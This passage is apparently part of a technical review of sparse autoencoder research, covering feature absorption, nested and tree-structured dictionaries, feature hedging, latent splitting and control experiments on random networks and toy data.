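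This protection depends on some prefix containing the parent's latent but not the child's. Nabeshima pointed out that a random prefix seldom ends between two neighbouring latents, and with fixed prefix sizes, no prefix separates two latents in the same group. The latents could also end up in the wrong order. A reader of Nabeshima's post gave the example of a parent that occurs on 30 per cent of inputs with strength 2 and a child that occurs on 15 per cent with strength 10. Leaving out the parent adds an average squared error of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while leaving out the child adds 0.15 × 100 = 15. The SAE would probably learn the child first and merge the parent into it. Training puts the latents that remove the most error first, and these are usually, but not always, the more general ones.

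### Female words in children's stories

Nabeshima first trained ordinary dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents on a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent responded to female words such as "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names. The 1,000-latent dictionary had a very similar latent, but it often didn't respond to "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. In an ordinary dictionary of 25,000 latents, the broad latent had split into narrower ones, and the closest match responded only to variants of "she".

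A nested dictionary of the same size, with the same average of 30 active latents, had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with those of the original female-words latent. It also had separate latents for Lily and Sue. At most places in the network, except at two locations near the input, nested dictionaries matched the latents of the smaller reference dictionaries better than ordinary dictionaries did. Nabeshima still found what looked like absorption, but less often. Reconstruction was somewhat worse, often about as good as that of an ordinary dictionary 0.4 times the size.

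These matches show that a large dictionary can keep a broad latent while adding narrow ones. They're weaker evidence that the network uses "female words" as a unit. The reference latent came from a small dictionary, and the inner part of a nested dictionary is trained under much the same pressures as one, so the two latents would probably match even if the network didn't use that unit.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

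Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on activations from layer 12, using 500 million tokens. They mainly compared nested dictionaries with BatchTopK, an ordinary design that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs and so fixes the average number of active latents. The table compares the two at an average of 40 active latents per token.

| | BatchTopK | Nested |
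|---|---|---|
| absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The gain was smaller in Jin and colleagues' comparison, where about 100 latents were active per token and ordinary dictionaries had much less absorption.

We should expect a slightly worse reconstruction, because absorption lets one active latent represent what would otherwise take two. A dictionary that avoids absorption therefore has fewer active latents left for the rest of the activation vector. The language model's predictions worsened less than we would expect from the variance figures. With larger numbers of active latents, the model predicted text about equally well from either kind of reconstruction.

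The researchers also varied how strongly they applied the method. With three nested levels instead of five, reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better, but absorption rose. With ten levels, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but reconstructions preserved predictions clearly less well and automatic interpretability scores were clearly worse. Giving less weight to the smaller prefixes also increased absorption. Because absorption varied with the strength of the method, the improvement is hard to attribute to an incidental difference between the two designs.

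The experiment therefore strongly supports the claim that the loss produces much of the absorption. Nabeshima and Bussmann's group chose the new loss because they predicted, from reasoning about sparsity and not superposition, that it would prevent gaps, and it reduced them in two quite different language models. Nested dictionaries also closed the gaps in toy data without superposition, recovering the features almost exactly, although Nabeshima reported that one latent sometimes got stuck.

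Nested training also made latents look less like composites. Bussmann and colleagues applied Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE test to dictionaries of 36,864 latents. The meta-SAEs explained 55 per cent of the variance in the latent directions of an ordinary dictionary and 42 per cent for a nested one. So nested latents still share a good deal with one another, but less than ordinary latents do.

On practical tasks the results were mostly favourable:

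- In 35 classification tasks covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, the single best latent from a nested dictionary was consistently more useful than the best from BatchTopK. The advantage over other designs appeared mainly when few latents were active.
- In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example with profession and gender always going together, and then remove the latents for gender. Nested dictionaries left the classifier better able to identify professions.
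- In targeted probe perturbation, researchers remove the latents for one class and check that only that class's classifier gets worse. Nested dictionaries again did considerably better than the alternatives.

As dictionary size grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, nested dictionaries improved or held steady on almost all measures, while the alternatives often got worse. Training a nested dictionary with five levels took about 50 per cent longer.

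Nested dictionaries gave less encouraging results on models trained only on chess and Othello, where researchers know which board features to look for and can check a dictionary against a list. They did about as well as the other designs when few latents were active and slightly worse when many were. Bussmann and colleagues attribute the decline to the chess model's small, 512-dimensional activation space. Nested training may have brought no gain because the contents of separate squares don't form much of a hierarchy for it to protect.

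### Feature hedging

The argument for nested training assumes that a small inner dictionary will learn a clean version of the parent. It usually won't. In the worked example, the inner latent can reduce its error by tilting towards the child. If θ is the angle of the tilt and the latent's activation is the projection of the input onto its direction, the inner dictionary's average error is

0.4 − 0.2 cos²θ − 0.1(cos θ + sin θ)²

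This is 0.1 when θ = 0 and reaches a minimum of 0.059 at 22.5 degrees, ignoring the sparsity penalty. The latent's direction is then (0.92, 0.38), and its activation is 0.92 when only the parent is present and 1.31 when the child is also present. Nabeshima had noticed that parents' latents tended to be slightly more active when their children were present, and had listed this as an open question.

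Soon after the post appeared, a reader found the reason by training a dictionary with a single latent on data with one parent feature and two child features. The reader expected the latent to learn the parent, but it learned the parent mixed with weaker versions of both children. The reader predicted that the other group's nested dictionaries would have the same problem, since their innermost levels were also too small.

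Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named the effect in *Feature Hedging* and studied it in detail. They began with two features at right angles in 50 dimensions and a dictionary with one latent, and varied only how often the features occurred together.

| Relation between the features | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|
| independent | the more common feature alone |
| second occurs only with the first | the first plus some of the second |
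| positively correlated | the same mixture under a weak penalty, the first alone under a strong one |
| negatively correlated | the first minus some of the second |

In the second case, the child's share of the latent's direction was about a quarter of the parent's, close to the 0.24 that the projection formula gives for the frequencies used in that experiment. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent the mixture in this case, because the child never occurs without the parent and so never makes the latent fire more often.

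The negative mixture probably involves the autoencoder's constant offset, which can supply an average amount of the second feature on every input. When the first feature is present, the second is less likely than usual, so the latent improves the reconstruction by subtracting some of it. With a second latent, the dictionary recovered both features exactly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated.

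Conjecture's 2022 claim about merging is therefore right for features that occur together, at least when the penalty is weak or one feature implies the other. It also holds without superposition, since these two features don't overlap and have 48 spare dimensions.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in smaller dictionaries, whereas absorption gets worse in larger ones. Using a smaller dictionary to avoid the gaps caused by absorption therefore increases the mixing caused by hedging.

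To look for hedging in real networks, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it for another 250 million tokens. They also continued training the original dictionary on the same tokens. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents should lose those parts. For each old latent, they measured how much of the difference between its directions in the two dictionaries lay in the space spanned by the new latents. They then subtracted the figure for 64 random directions and averaged over all the old latents.

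On Gemma 2 2B, the result was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. The values near zero are hard to interpret because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and differences between two training runs may well be concentrated in the same directions as the new latents. Comparing against random directions doesn't correct for that, so a small positive result could occur without any hedging and is weaker evidence of it than the steep fall with dictionary size.

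In one case the researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most in that direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. This is close to feature splitting on the smallest possible scale, because the narrow latent took over part of what a broader one represented, and the broader one stayed in the dictionary. It's only one example, but it shows the change happening within a dictionary, whereas most evidence of splitting comes from comparing separately trained dictionaries.

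### Balancing gaps against mixtures

Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's latent, and absorption removes that latent's response to the child, so the two might cancel out. Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by multiplying the inner dictionary's loss by a weight β. Setting β to 0 gives an ordinary dictionary, and setting it to 1 gives a standard nested one.

In the worked example, suppose that the child's latent completes the reconstruction whenever both features are present. The full dictionary then has an error only when the parent occurs alone, averaging 0.2 sin²θ. Adding this to β times the inner error, the best tilt satisfies

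tan 2θ = β/(1 + β)

The tilt is about 13 degrees with β = 1 and about 6 degrees with β = 0.25. But lowering β also reduces the penalty for absorption, so absorption lowers the total loss once λ exceeds about 0.43, rather than 1.7.

In a toy dataset with one parent and three equally common children, Chanin and colleagues found that β = 0.25 gave almost exactly the right latents. When the children occurred on 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's inputs, no single β worked for all three. At the best compromise, 0.17, the parent's latent still contained a little of the most common child and fired too weakly on the rarest. These dictionaries started with the correct latents, so the experiment tested whether training would keep them, which is easier than finding them.

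They then trained nested dictionaries with five levels and 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. These dictionaries did better than both standard nested and ordinary ones on probing, targeted probe perturbation and splitting, and absorption stayed low. Spurious correlation removal worked better with higher weights, and Bussmann and colleagues had also found that it got worse when they reduced the weight of the inner levels, so no one setting seems best for every purpose. The researchers couldn't explain why spurious correlation removal differed from targeted probe perturbation, since the two should measure much the same thing.

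Later latents contribute nothing to an earlier prefix's reconstruction, but in the standard design the errors of the larger prefixes still influence how the early latents train. When Bussmann and colleagues blocked that influence, absorption fell further at low numbers of active latents, but results on probing and spurious correlation removal got worse. That would fit with more hedging, because the early latents then have only their own small dictionary's error to reduce. Some later descriptions of the method claim more than this evidence supports. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies nested dictionaries to data about users' choices instead of language, states that later latents can't change earlier prefixes and that this prevents absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) more cautiously presents nested training as a strong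 starting point that leaves some of these faults in place.

### Sorting an ordinary dictionary

A simpler way to get a small dictionary from a large one is to rank the latents after training and keep the top ones. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this with nested training, which they had also developed independently. They wanted a progressive code, one that still gives a reasonable reconstruction when cut off at any length.

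The experiments used dictionaries of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents, trained on activations from the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. Latents in the ordinary dictionaries were sorted by average squared activation. The nested dictionaries reconstructed activations better at every cut-off and better preserved the language model's predictions, but at full size the two kinds were nearly equal.

When the dictionaries were sorted by latent importance, the top 16,000 latents from the medium dictionary reconstructed better than the top 16,000 from the largest one. Peter and Søgaard suggest that this is because of splitting. When a broad latent splits into narrower ones, its importance is divided among them, so some fall outside the top 16,000 and are dropped. If they are right, this also explains why nested training does better, since a prefix that must work alone needs latents broad enough to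 cover what the narrower ones cover together.

The ordinary dictionaries were easier to interpret, however. A language model predicted activations from short descriptions less accurately for nested dictionaries than for ordinary ones trained in the same way, although about as accurately as for the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. Within the nested dictionary, the average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost. Bussmann and colleagues found nested and ordinary dictionaries about equally interpretable at a deeper layer and with ten times as much training data, so the disadvantage may not be general.

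Peter and Søgaard suggest that nested training puts the most meaningful latents first. But general latents are also easier to describe in a few words. An outer latent that corrects an inner one on particular inputs may work well and still be hard to summarise, because what it adds depends on what the inner latent already supplies.

### Building the tree into the dictionary

A nested dictionary orders its latents but doesn't specify which latents are children of which. Researchers usually treat a broad latent as the parent of a narrow one if the broad latent is active on nearly all the tokens that activate the narrow one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this criterion, which they call activation coverage, produces many false pairs.

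One of their examples is a latent with no recognisable meaning that is active on about 20 per cent of tokens. Many narrow latents fire only where it is also active, so by this criterion it is the parent of them all. In another example, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", has two sensible children and a third that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". The third counts as a child because the time latent is weakly active on those words, and the criterion includes any activation above zero.

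Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child's latent is active, and treat the probe's direction as the true direction of the child's concept. The parent's and child's directions must both be similar to the probe's, so a pair's score is the smaller of the two cosine similarities. The political latent fails this test because its probe direction has little similarity to the direction for time.

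The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns latents to parents during training. The autoencoder sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active. The loss is again a sum of errors over successively larger parts of the dictionary, one for each layer of the tree. Training periodically gives new parents to latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens, favouring parents that are active on inputs where a lot of error remains. Cao and colleagues report that this design finds many more valid parent-child pairs than earlier designs. They also report lower reconstruction error than an ordinary dictionary, and absorption and splitting at least as low as in nested dictionaries.

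The number of valid pairs is weak evidence about the network, because the design almost guarantees that pairs will be valid. The gate makes activation coverage perfect for every assigned pair, and Cao and colleagues prove that the gate and the loss together push a parent's direction towards its child's concept. The probe's labels come from the dictionary's own latents, so it isn't independent evidence either. The reconstruction result is more informative. If activations had no tree-like structure, forcing the latents into a tree should have made reconstruction worse, and apparently it didn't.

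### A parent and children from one continuous feature

Even a good fit can appear where the network has no parent and no children. Suppose again that a network represents a single feature by directions spread evenly over a 60-degree fan, and that every activation vector has length 1. Let m be the direction through the middle of the fan and n the direction at right angles to it. An input at an angle φ from the middle is then

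x = cos φ · m + sin φ · n

If the inner part of a nested dictionary has one latent, the best direction for that latent is m, which leaves an average squared error of about 0.087. Two outer latents with directions n and −n can then complete the reconstruction exactly. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, no other dictionary has a lower loss. The network represents one continuous quantity, but the dictionary divides it at the middle of the fan. The result looks like a small hierarchy, with one latent active on every input and two others that divide those inputs between them.

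The success of nested training shows that the loss helps determine how general or specific the latents are. Two dictionaries of the same size, describing the same activations, can differ in whether they contain a latent for female words. Researchers need some further reason to prefer one loss before they can conclude that its dictionary has the right level of detail. In the comments on Nabeshima's post, one participant doubted that there was an agreed answer even for toy data. If a parent usually occurs with one of its two children, a latent meaning "any of these cases" would naturally point partly towards both children. Calling that a mistake assumes that the parent alone is the right unit. Another participant replied that if a method can't recover the known features of a simple toy model, there is little reason to trust its results on a real network.

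Interventions could help show which latents match the units the network itself uses, but the tests so far are indirect. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal change the activations and measure the effect on classifiers that researchers trained on labels they had chosen. A dictionary can separate those labels cleanly whether or not the language model computes with them. The model's own predictions are better evidence. Nested dictionaries preserve these predictions about as well as ordinary ones do, at least when enough latents are active, even though they reconstruct less of the activations. This suggests that the extra variance captured by ordinary dictionaries has little effect on the model's output. A more direct test would remove the latent for female words and check whether the model then treats "Lily" as a name without a gender but still identifies it as Lily.

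## Splitting where superposition is absent or controlled

If the training loss partly determines how finely a dictionary divides a network's activations, any such method may produce splitting. Neuroscientists see a similar effect when they use independent component analysis to divide brain scans into networks of regions that are active together. When they increase the number of components, large networks generally break up into subnetworks. If almost any decomposition method produces finer parts when given more components, we can learn little about superposition from splitting in sparse autoencoders.

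### Finer groups with and without real groups

Clustering is a simple way to show how a longer list of parts affects different kinds of data. Suppose a program sorts numbers into k groups and replaces each number with its group's average. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they have no real groups. The average squared error is 1/(12k²), so doubling the number of groups always divides it by four.

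Now suppose the numbers fall into three equally common clumps, centred on 0, 1 and 2 and each 0.1 wide. Going from one group to three reduces the error from 0.6675 to 0.0008, a factor of about 800. Going from three groups to six cuts each clump in half and reduces the error by a factor of only four. The program keeps making finer groups in both datasets, but only in the second does the improvement suddenly slow, after three groups.

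A charge for each group makes the splitting stop. The table gives the number of groups with the lowest total of error and charges.

| Charge per group | Evenly spread numbers | Three clumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 3 |

The evenly spread numbers also settle at three groups at the higher charge, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the groups are real. The clumped numbers form three groups at any charge between about 0.0003 and 0.16, whereas the number of groups for the evenly spread numbers changes with the charge.

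Extra latents help much less on high-dimensional data without structure. Shi and colleagues describe a control by Gao and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. Leaving aside a constant part of the error that larger dictionaries don't remove, doubling the dictionary reduced the error by less than 3 per cent on the noise and by about 16 per cent on the real activations. So real activations contain some structure for extra latents to describe, but it needn't be a list of separate features, since finer division also reduces the error on the evenly spread numbers.

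### A two-valued property spread over ten latents

The clearest case of unwanted splitting in interpretability research involves a property with only two values. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) gave GPT-2 Small incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model should complete the sentence with the name that appears only once, here Mary. The property is whether that name comes first or second, which the model uses to find the answer.

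The researchers first built a dictionary by hand. For each value of each property, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. To change the position recorded in an activation, they subtracted the vector for the old position and added the vector for the new one. After this edit, the model gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time as it did when they replaced the whole activation with one from a suitable prompt. One direction for each position is therefore nearly enough to control this part of the model's behaviour.

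Sparse autoencoders trained on activations from these prompts divided the position much more finely. In one attention head that helps copy the answer, they spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same position, and the sets mostly didn't overlap. Makelov and colleagues could find no clear meaning in them.

The dictionaries did this while leaving out other information. The same activations record both names, and the dictionaries often had a latent for nearly every answer name. But they never had more than 22 good latents out of a possible 216 for the repeated names, even when allowed up to 8,192 latents. The vectors for repeated names are somewhat shorter than those for answer names, and when the researchers shrank the answer-name vectors, latents for more of the repeated names appeared. A dictionary can evidently keep dividing a property it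 already represents before it has covered the others.

Overfitting doesn't fully explain the split, because dictionaries trained from different random starts, or on different sets of prompts, had position latents that resembled one another more than chance would predict. The latents may therefore reflect a real pattern in the activations, such as combinations of position with particular names. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that position may not be part of the most compact description of the model's internal states, even though people find it a natural property to name.

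### How a thousand random latents beat two correct ones

Makelov and colleagues also constructed a dataset with only two real components. Each data point is either μ or −μ, plus noise, in 100 dimensions. The vector μ has length 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. A sensible dictionary would have two latents, one along μ and one along −μ.

They compared the best dictionary of this kind with one of 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from the data distribution. The random dictionary had the lower total loss at every penalty they compared, up to the point where the two correct latents hardly ever fired. They estimated the losses over the whole distribution rather than a training sample, so more data wouldn't change the result.

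This happens because noise contributes 100 of a data point's average squared length of 104. The two correct latents can reconstruct only the part of each point that lies along μ, which accounts for 5 of the 104 on average. A random direction usually fits a given point badly, but one of 1,000 is likely to fit rather well. The best match covers a length of about 3.5, compared with about 2 for the correct latent, so using it alone reduces the squared error by about 12.

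The penalty doesn't reverse this. If a direction covers a length t of the data point, giving its latent the best activation lowers the loss by

(t − λ/2)²

provided that t is greater than λ/2. With λ = 2, this is 1 for a typical point and its correct latent, and 6.25 for the best of the random ones. The random dictionary's encoder uses a threshold to let only well-matched latents fire, which gives it much of this advantage.

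This mechanism differs from the one that produces composite latents in Till's argument, because there are no features here to combine. The extra latents fit noise around two points, much as a clustering program splits a single cluster. There is also no superposition, because the two components lie along a single line in a 100-dimensional space.

The dataset is extreme, since noise makes up about 96 per cent of the squared length. If the noise were a tenth as strong, the best random latent would cover a length of about 2.1, hardly more than the correct latent covers. A hand-built dictionary also doesn't show what training will produce, but the large dictionaries that the researchers trained on the original data reliably used many latents.

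The same thing could be happening with the position latents in GPT-2 small. Prompts that share a position still differ in other ways, and a latent that fits a few of them closely can reconstruct some of those differences along with the position. The two-component dataset makes this plausible, but the experiments don't show that it is the cause.

### A task that limits the number of features

Nobody knows how many features a dictionary should find in a language model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network whose task limits that number. Each input has twelve bits, four for each of three tasks, and a marker for the task to perform. The network has to decide whether that task's bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Only 3 × 2⁴ = 48 combinations of task and relevant bits affect the answer, and the network has 64 hidden neurons,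 so it has no obvious need for superposition.

They trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on the hidden layer and measured an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation. If n latents have equal shares, F is n. Latents that are rarely or weakly active add very little to F.

With penalty weights of 0.1 and 1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, F kept growing across all the dictionary sizes tested, and with a weight of 10, the latents stopped representing anything. Bereska and colleagues conclude that an adequate penalty reveals the network's structure, while a weak one lets the autoencoder split single features into spurious pieces.

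We would expect this plateau from the Conjecture researchers' 2022 argument about dictionary size, but some splitting barely changes F. When a latent with share p of the activation splits into two equal halves, F is multiplied by 2ᵖ. If every latent splits in two, F doubles, so a plateau rules that out. But splitting a latent with only 0.1 per cent of the activation raises F by less than 0.1 per cent. Anthropic's larger dictionaries gained mostly rare latents, and these could keep splitting while F stayed almost flat.

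F can also grow without any latent becoming narrower. The autoencoders in this experiment use the same weights to compute a latent's activation and to reconstruct the input from it. Replacing a latent with four copies, each with weights half as large, gives the same reconstruction. This raises F, because the activation spreads over four latents that all fire on the same inputs. The copies double the L1 penalty for that latent, so a strong penalty discourages them much more than a weak one. Some of the growth at 0.01 could therefore come from copies or other ways of spreading activation, rather than from splitting in Anthropic's sense.

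This result seems to conflict with the first-letter experiments, where splits were more common in sparser dictionaries. Here, a weaker penalty produces more latents. The shared weights may explain part of the difference, since they also prevented absorption in the first-letter study's toy models. The design thus removes one of the main ways a penalty encourages splitting, so ordinary dictionaries might not level off at the same settings.

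In another experiment, Bereska and colleagues applied dictionaries of 100 latents to small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. F was about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting, both in networks compiled from a written program and in networks trained from scratch. They tried to force superposition by compressing the networks into fewer dimensions, but the networks began to fail instead. The dictionaries had many more latents than they needed, and most were barely used. The experiment used only one dictionary size, so it doesn't measure splitting, but it suggests that heavy splitting isn't inevitable when the data are simple.

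### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another kind of control removes what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They compared these autoencoders with ones for the ordinary trained models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

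A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to recognise the tokens on which the latent fired. In many settings it scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially with the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained models a new random vector for a token each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. So latents can be easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing, as long as each token has a consistent vector.

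In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, while in random networks latents at every depth tended to fire on only one or a few. The contrast is sharper in chess because researchers know the state of the board. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries for a trained chess model scored 0.48 on how well single latents matched board properties, compared with 0.11 for a random model.

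Heap and colleagues didn't measure splitting. In one model, they varied the dictionary size from 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions, but only to check that their scores didn't depend on it. Their measure of token variety can't detect the kind of splitting that puzzled Anthropic's researchers. A latent for every "the" and a latent for "the" in physics each fire on a single token, so both count as equally simple. To test for splitting, one could count how many latents respond to "the" at each dictionary size, in a trained network and in a random one. If the count grew equally fast in both, most of the splitting would not need learned features.

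Even that result wouldn't separate splitting from superposition, because randomising a network removes its learned features but not necessarily superposition. The Pythia models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, many times their number of dimensions, so even random token vectors have to overlap. The tokens are also sparse, since most are absent from any given position. Heap and colleagues suggest that the input may already be in superposition and that a random network may preserve this or even add to it.

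### Dictionaries with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained the rest. Another fixed the weights that determine when latents fire. In the least restrictive version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

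The restricted dictionaries scored close to ordinary ones on several standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a latent for a given property, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the network. Shi and colleagues note that the editing comparison is informative at only one of the three places tested, because all the dictionaries scored about 0.5 at the other two. Makelov and colleagues had found a clearer difference on the names task, where dictionaries with fixed random directions gave much less control over the model than trained ones.

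This study doesn't measure splitting either, since it used one dictionary size for each language model. But its restrictions limit the form splitting could take. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so a dictionary of fixed, evenly drawn random directions can't form tight clusters like those in Anthropic's model. It could still divide inputs more finely as it grew, because a longer list of random directions contains a better match for each input.

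The least restrictive version allows weak clusters. Each latent can turn by up to 37 degrees, so any number of them can turn toward a common direction and reach a similarity of 0.36 with one another. In the earlier example, the composites for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics had a higher similarity, 0.5. Comparing these dictionaries at several sizes would show how much of the splitting depends on freely learned directions.

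Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, which guarantees superposition. About 20 features were active at a time, and each dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the other three designs almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other designs only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

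Conjecture's 2022 experiment had recovered its features almost completely, but with only two features per dimension, not 32. The newer result shows that a dictionary can have exactly the right number of latents without containing the right features. Even if a network has a definite list of features, the count of latents may level off at a different number or never level off.

### Results that would separate the explanations

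A plateau would be evidence for a fixed set of features, since composites of existing features and finer divisions of a continuous one can both keep increasing in number. But a strong enough penalty on extra parts also produces a plateau in data with no real groups, so the level of the plateau is more informative than its existence. The level should stay the same when researchers change the penalty or the design of the autoencoder, as it did for the three clumps, and it should agree with a count obtained in some other way. To support superposition specifically, it would also have to be higher than the number of dimensions. The parity experiment doesn't meet these conditions. Bereska and colleagues warn that their absolute counts change with the settings and recommend using them only to compare networks measured in the same way.

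Testing how split latents affect the network's output would provide evidence that doesn't depend on a count. In the names task, researchers could take a prompt on which one position latent is active and replace that latent with another for the same position. If the two are interchangeable, the network's answer should stay the same. If the network uses the distinction between them, some part of its output should change in a way that fits the prompts on which the second latent normally fires. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that these latents have distinct roles and found none.

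Split latents can fail such a test. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which an ordinary dictionary had 593 latents for the direction with the most variance at one place in a network. Changing the activations along that direction had no effect on the output, except at the first token of a text. A dictionary trained to preserve the network's output had only two latents for the same direction. Most of the 593 therefore described variation that the network wasn't using.

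Distinct effects would show that a division matters to the network, but features at right angles can also have distinct effects. To test the role of superposition, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the features fixed, for example by training a narrow and a wide network on the same artificial data and applying dictionaries of the same sizes to both. The features would overlap in the narrow network but have room for separate directions in the wide one. If latents split equally often in both, overlap between features doesn't cause the splitting.
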